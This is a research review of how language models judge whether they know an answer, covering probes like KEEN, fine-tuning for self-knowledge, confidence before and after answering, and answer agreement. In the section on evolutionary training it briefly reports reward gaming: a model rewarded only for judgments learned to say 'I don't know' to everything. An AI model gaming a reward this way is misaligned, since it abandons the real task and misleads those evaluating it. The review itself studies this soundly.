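Gottesman and Geva tested whether KEEN, their probe that reads only a subject's name, could detect new knowledge in a model. They trained LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and scored each subject with a probe trained beforehand. On average, accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16 and the subject's KEEN score rose by 0.18.

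The close match doesn't show that KEEN detected the new facts. A Wikipedia article about a person states facts and repeats the person's name, so the training increased both familiarity and retrievability. A probe that measured only exposure to the name could have given the same result.

The subjects that the model was not trained on are more informative. The model became less accurate about them, but their KEEN scores stayed about the same. Gottesman and Geva examined 85 subjects that showed this pattern. Average accuracy on these subjects fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49, so the scores did not follow how well the model could retrieve facts about them.

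A stable KEEN score could reflect either facts still stored in the model or the unchanged familiarity of the subject's name. Either way, the probe would be wrong about whether the model could answer. When the researchers took the name's hidden states from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the network, bypassing most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were still in the model, but its later layers had stopped producing them.

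### Training a model to judge its own knowledge

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve models' judgments while ruling out shortcuts, including familiarity. They asked each question twice in separate conversations, once for the answer and once for a "yes" or "no" on whether the model knew it. They measured the judgment with a statistic from psychology:

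d′ = z(share of "yes" when the answer is right) − z(share of "yes" when the answer is wrong)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that outputs "yes" for 84% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1. If it outputs "yes" equally often for both, its d′ is 0, however accurate its answers are.

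The training method imitates evolution. In each of 750 rounds, the researchers made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, tested them on trivia questions, and moved the model toward the copies that did best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another for a correct judgment. When the researchers gave points only for the judgment, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its judgments easy to get right.

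With both rewards, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 0.29 to 1.02 in the 3B version and from 0.64 to 0.94 in the 7B version. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 without this training. The improvement carried over to three other question sets, to questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, and to a prompt that let the model reply "I don't know".

These controls make it unlikely that the models merely learned the wording of the prompt or quirks of one dataset, but the models could still be relying on familiarity. A model that learned to say "yes" when it recognized a name would also improve on other question sets, and often in other languages, so a large gain after training is not enough to show self-knowledge. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but part of that gain may come from measuring confidence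 with a trained probe instead of having the model state it in words.

To address familiarity, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They taught the smallest Qwen model half of the question-and-answer pairs, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52% but left d′ at about 0.2. They then gave it the judgment training, using only ordinary trivia, and d′ on the fictional questions rose to 0.65. They conclude that the model's reports had become linked to its new knowledge, independently of familiarity.

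The other reported figures make this result much weaker. After the judgment training, the model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, and its judgments agreed with its results on 48.97%. A model that always said "no" would have agreed on 48.91%, the share it got wrong. This 0.06-point difference, together with a d′ of 0.65, implies that the model said "yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. The d′ therefore depends on very few "yes" replies, and the model denied knowing nearly all the facts it had learned. An AUROC for the underlying yes/no scores would show whether they still ranked the questions the model got right above those it got wrong.

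Using invented events also doesn't remove familiarity, because the training itself made some of the questions familiar. An accuracy of about 51% would be expected if the test covered both halves of the dataset and the model had learned only the half it was taught. In that case, it could beat chance by recognizing questions it had seen. But if both halves asked about the same events, recognizing the names alone would not have helped. Separate results for taught and untaught questions about the same event would test the familiarity explanation almost directly.

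### Exposure without the answer

A full test would use three groups of invented people and ask the model, before it answers, whether it knows each person's birthplace.

| Training texts | If the judgment follows familiarity | If it follows retrievability |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention the person | "No" | "No" |
| Mention the person often but withhold the birthplace | "Yes" | "No" |
| Mention the person equally often and give the birthplace | "Yes" | "Yes" |

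The average yes/no scores for the three groups would divide the effect of training into two parts:

exposure effect = score with birthplace withheld − score for people never mentioned

teaching effect = score with birthplace given − score with birthplace withheld

If the three scores were 0.10, 0.50 and 0.70, the exposure effect would be 0.40 and the teaching effect 0.20, so two-thirds of the increase would come from exposure to the name. A teaching effect of zero would support the strong version of the familiarity reading, provided that the model had learned the birthplaces.

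The training should use ordinary documents, so that the model can't recognize the test questions. For some people, the researchers should withhold the employer instead of the birthplace, so that the type of question can't explain the result. Some texts should also refer to a birthplace without naming it, such as by saying that Varnholt often visited the town where she was born. Otherwise, the model might say "yes" because it had often seen her name near words about birth, rather than because it could retrieve the town.

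No study found so far withholds one fact about a person in this way and then tests the model's judgment, but two existing designs would let researchers remove one fact about a person and keep the rest. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses invented people with four attributes, including university and year of birth, and asks about one attribute at a time. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) trains models from scratch on structured facts, so researchers know exactly which facts each model has seen.

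The closest experiment is in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which taught models six attributes of each invented person, such as birthplace and employer. When asked about people who were not in its training data, a model made up attributes, but with less confidence than for people who were. Either reading predicts this, because the model had both been exposed to the people in its training data and learned facts about them.

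*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examined a related judgment, whether a named thing is real. After a model was trained on documents that confidently described things that don't exist, its separation between real and invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620. Its confidence that real things were real stayed at about 0.95, so the separation fell because the model rated invented things as more likely to be real. The documents also included claims about the things they named, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a name.

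## Judging before and after trying to recall the answer

Most of the judgments discussed so far are based on the question alone, before the model tries to answer. A model can also judge after producing an answer or some reasoning. If the earlier judgments rest mainly on familiarity, letting the model try first may be a simple remedy.

### What each judgment predicts

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that the two judgments estimate different probabilities:

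judgment before = P(correct, given the question)

judgment after = P(correct, given the question, the reasoning and the answer)

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and is right six times. Ideally, it would judge its chance of being right as 0.75 before each answer, and afterward as 1 for each of the six right answers and 0 for each of the two wrong ones.

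Even with perfect knowledge of the model, a judgment made beforehand is therefore limited in how well it can rank individual answers. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and 25% on the rest, and it answers 100 of each. A judge given these exact chances correctly ranks 75 × 75 = 5,625 of the 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer and ties on 3,750, so its AUROC is 0.75. A judge that sees the answers could in principle reach 1. The limit disappears if the model always picks the most likely token, because it then gives the same answer each time it is asked a question.

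The two judgments can also draw on different evidence. Before answering, a model has little evidence besides the familiarity of the names and wording in the question, unless it has already begun to recall the answer internally. Its layers can extract a fact before it writes a word, but they may not do so when the prompt asks whether it can answer, because the next word should be "yes" or "no". After an attempt, the model can use signs of how recall went, such as how probable the words of its answer were and whether its reasoning kept leading to the same name.

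Seo and colleagues prefer to test self-knowledge with judgments made before the model tries to recall the answer, because judging a visible answer can become a test of reading comprehension. If a model judges better after answering, that is useful, but it isn't necessarily evidence of self-knowledge.

### Two accounts from psychology

The distinction comes from research on how people judge whether they know something. According to the cue-familiarity account, people judge by how familiar the terms of the question are. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, had people decide quickly whether they knew the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to work it out. Practice on 25 + 39 made them more likely to claim they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, which they had not seen.

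According to the accessibility account, people judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind when they try to recall it, whether or not it is correct. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, had people study a meaningless string of letters, recall as many letters as they could, and rate their chance of recognizing the whole string later. Their ratings rose with both the number of correct letters and the number of incorrect letters they recalled. The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, because most of the letters they recalled were correct.

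Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity acts first and determines whether people search their memory, and that what the search brings up then affects their judgment. They tested this with general-knowledge questions that varied in how familiar they were and how much they brought to mind. When people judged after a delay, having more come to mind raised their judgments mostly if the question was familiar. This pattern did not appear when they judged immediately.

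The familiarity reading resembles the cue-familiarity account. The accessibility account suggests that a language model's judgment could instead depend on recall, but not on whether the recalled answer is right. Such a judgment would use more than familiarity, but would still accept Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace if that answer came easily. Koriat also argued that people asked only for a judgment normally make a quick attempt to remember anyway. The same could be true of a model, so the timing of a judgment doesn't show what it depends on.

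### Judgments about questions a model always gets wrong

Fu and colleagues tested whether a model's judgment changes with the consistency of its answers when none of them is right. They had a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answer 5,000 trivia questions 16 times each, and kept the 1,149 on which all 16 answers were wrong. They measured consistency as the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common one, and compared it with the model's yes/no score for whether it could answer the question.

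| Share giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 31 | 0.81 |

The average judgment nearly doubled between the first row and the last, although the model's accuracy was zero in every row. The accessibility account would predict this increase if an answer comes to mind more strongly when the model keeps repeating it. The model judged each question without seeing its sampled answers, so some recall may have begun before it wrote anything.

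However, familiarity could produce the same pattern. A model may report more confidence about a famous person and also have a stronger habitual answer about them, and the researchers did not compare equally familiar subjects. The relation was also weak, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and the highest average comes from only 31 questions. The researchers had already trained this model to judge its own knowledge, and without the same test on a model that lacked this training, the result doesn't show whether the training created this sensitivity.

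In another experiment, the researchers kept 1,460 questions the same and changed the short texts placed before them. They first removed any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

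Incorrect sentences on the right topic did more than correct ones to raise the model's judgment that it knew the answer, and they slightly lowered its accuracy. Unrelated words reduced the judgment by more than two-thirds without lowering accuracy. The judgment evidently depended heavily on whether relevant material was present, and much less on whether that material helped. A model's own reasoning is also text on the right topic, so incorrect reasoning could have a similar effect.

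### Asking again partway through a solution

Fu and colleagues also examined how a model's judgment develops as it works on a problem. They had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write solutions to mathematics problems, then showed it longer and longer opening portions of each solution, asking each time whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the model saw more of a solution, its score moved toward 1 if its final verdict was "yes" and toward 0 if it was "no".

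The AUROC they plotted for this experiment also rose, but it measures how well an early score predicts the model's own final verdict, not whether the solution was correct. A model that became certain of every wrong solution would also get a high AUROC if its early scores predicted that certainty.

A separate run on 440 problems compared correct solutions with incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.60 when the model saw only the question, 0.67 with half of its reasoning, and 0.91 with all of it. The model's growing certainty was therefore at least partly justified. Most of the improvement came from the second half of the reasoning, which is more likely to contain the result or an obvious failure to reach one. A mathematical solution also contains steps that the model can check, whereas an answer to "In which city was she born?" usually doesn't.

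They then trained a model to write a short passage of reasoning, judge whether it could answer, and either answer or explain what it didn't know. On trivia questions it had not been taught, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.81, and the share of wrongly answered questions that it judged answerable fell from 48% to 43%. This stage also rewarded correct judgments directly, so the reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

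### Confidence before and after on the same questions

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) provides the most direct comparison in current commercial models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were told not to attempt each problem at first, only to estimate their chance of solving it. They then answered with written reasoning. Finally, they were shown the question and their own answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

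Kale measured calibration with the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 answers, 75% of which are right, and 0.5 to another 40, half of which are right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

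| Model | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 48.3 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
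| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.70 | 34.1 | 47.2 |

On trivia, where familiarity should matter most, answering first raised the AUROC by only 0.04 or 0.05, which is within the margin of error on each figure. It barely changed calibration. Claude's judgments improved greatly on mathematics but got worse on logic puzzles. The mathematics result may be partly an artifact, because Kale limited replies to 450 tokens. If that cut some solutions short, Claude could have recognized failures by seeing that they were unfinished.

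Smaller models show a similar gain on factual questions. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.61 before answering and 0.66 afterward, and every model improved. Probes on their hidden states scored 0.70 before answering, already above the stated confidence after answering, and 0.76 afterward. Some of the probes' lead may come from features of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

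Kale then trained a predictor on only the hidden states from before the answer to match the scores of the probe that used the hidden states from after it. The predictor reached 0.73 on factual questions, about halfway between the two probes. Some of what the later probe detects is therefore predictable before the model answers. Recall may already have begun by then, but the question's topic could also help predict the later probe's score.

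Kale's factual questions included PopQA, which records each subject's page views, but the results pool famous and obscure subjects. Splitting them by popularity would be more informative. If Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account applied to language models, trying to answer should improve judgments mostly for familiar subjects, because the models would do little searching for answers about unfamiliar ones.

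The nearest substitute is a set of 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local events in India, which Kale used to test the two commercial models. The AUROCs for judgments made before answering were 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing. Answering first raised both by 0.06, a little more than on ordinary trivia. Calibration improved much more, with the error falling from 42 to 29 points for GPT-5.4 and from 38 to 26 for Claude. Trying to answer may have provided evidence of how little the models knew about such events in general, but no clear evidence of which answers were wrong. These questions differ from ordinary trivia in more than obscurity, though translating the trivia questions into Marathi changed calibration far less.

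### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they have more to draw on when they judge afterward. Finlay and colleagues trained reasoning models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using several ways of rewarding accurate confidence, then tested them on trivia. The versions that judged only beforehand had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.50, while those scored on a judgment after answering had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87.

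That gap is much larger than Kale's, but it compares separately trained models rather than two judgments by the same model. Judgments made beforehand may also have been harder to train. The researchers' own method asks for both judgments, and those made beforehand collapsed to a few values unless the researchers trained them first. On mathematics, the larger model that judged only beforehand had a calibration error of just 2.3 points but an AUROC of 0.51, apparently because it gave nearly every problem the same score, close to its average accuracy.

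The method with both judgments compares the same model's confidence before and after it reasons. On questions outside mathematics, reasoning moved the smaller model's confidence slightly in the right direction, raising it by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, calibration error rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions was zero, so the increases must come from higher confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6 to 21 points when its reasoning limit was raised from zero to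 384 tokens. However, its task was to predict how much confidence climate experts had expressed in a statement, which is quite different from recalling a fact.

### How an attempt can mislead

A wrong answer can itself count as evidence that it is correct, because once a model has written a specific name or date, the text contains a plausible answer that the model may have no independent way to check. Kale had two people sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. Answers with made-up facts had the highest average confidence, at 0.84 before the attempt and 0.76 after it, so seeing the invented details lowered the models' confidence only slightly. These figures may overstate how confident such errors are, because the sorting rule defined them as confident fabrications and put answers that hedged between alternatives in another group.

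*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gives a programming example in which a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt, then raised it to 82% after seeing plausible but incorrect code. More generally, GPT and Claude models were less overconfident before an attempt than in a standard review of the finished work. They were best calibrated when asked to review the work adversarially, so the instructions for the review may matter as much as its timing.

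Confidence partway through a task was also a poor predictor of success in that work. It usually fell as the models progressed, but by almost the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that changes in confidence were useful only near the end of long tasks. Confidence at the final step was 15 points higher than during the first 70% of the work when the model had succeeded, and 6 points lower when it had failed. A model may therefore have to finish an attempt before its confidence becomes informative.

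Models may also be biased toward what they have just said. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests for this by presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Any difference in confidence would have to come from who appears to have written the answer. If models are more confident in their own replies, showing a model its answer as someone else's might be an easy way to get a more critical judgment.

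### What agreement among answers can detect

Another way to use an attempt is to make several and see whether they agree, which doesn't require the model to rate itself. If a model gives each possible answer with probability p, the chance that two attempts match is

agreement = sum of p² over all possible answers

The formula doesn't include which answer is right. Three invented cases show what follows:

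| Case | Probabilities of the answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Right answer 0.9, one wrong answer 0.1 | 0.82 |
| The model guesses | Ten wrong answers, 0.1 each | 0.10 |
| The model has a stable error | One wrong answer 0.9, right answer 0.1 | 0.82 |

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can reveal guesses about facts it never learned, such as a person's birthday, because nothing in the model favors one wrong answer over the others and its answers vary. But a model can also give the same wrong answer each time, for example because of a strong learned association, and agreement can't distinguish that error from knowledge.

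How well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how common each kind of error is. If a model's right answers and stable errors all had an agreement of 0.82, its scattered guesses all had lower agreement, and 80% of its wrong answers were scattered guesses while 20% were stable errors, the AUROC would be 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.90. If all the wrong answers were stable errors, it would be 0.5.

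In Fu and colleagues' sample, scattered guesses were far more common than stable errors. On 840 of the 1,149 questions that the model always got wrong, no answer appeared more than three times in 16 attempts. The same wrong answer appeared at least 13 times on only 31 questions. Checking for agreement would therefore have flagged most of these questions. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on a strong association are much more common for famous subjects, so stable errors probably make up a larger share of mistakes about them. A test that mixes famous and obscure names, like the one in the Bielik study, can make agreement look more reliable than it is for famous names alone.

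Training can also weaken the signal. After Fu and colleagues taught a model new facts in the conventional way, three measures of agreement had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.57 on questions outside the training set. They suggest the training changed how the model's answers vary, so the same amount of agreement no longer meant the same thing.

These methods take more computation than asking beforehand. Kale estimates that an answer followed by a judgment takes about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as a judgment alone, and sampling 16 answers takes far more. If the user needs an answer anyway, a single judgment afterward adds little computation. If the judgment is used to decide whether to search before answering, the model has to generate an answer first, and the gain on trivia in Kale's tests was small.

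Drawing more samples doesn't help with stable errors, because it only estimates more precisely how often the model repeats itself. Asking in a different way may help. A model that always names the wrong city as someone's birthplace might contradict itself when asked to list people born in that city, although a strong enough association could produce the same error in both answers. A reliable document is a better check, because it doesn't depend on what the model associates with the name.
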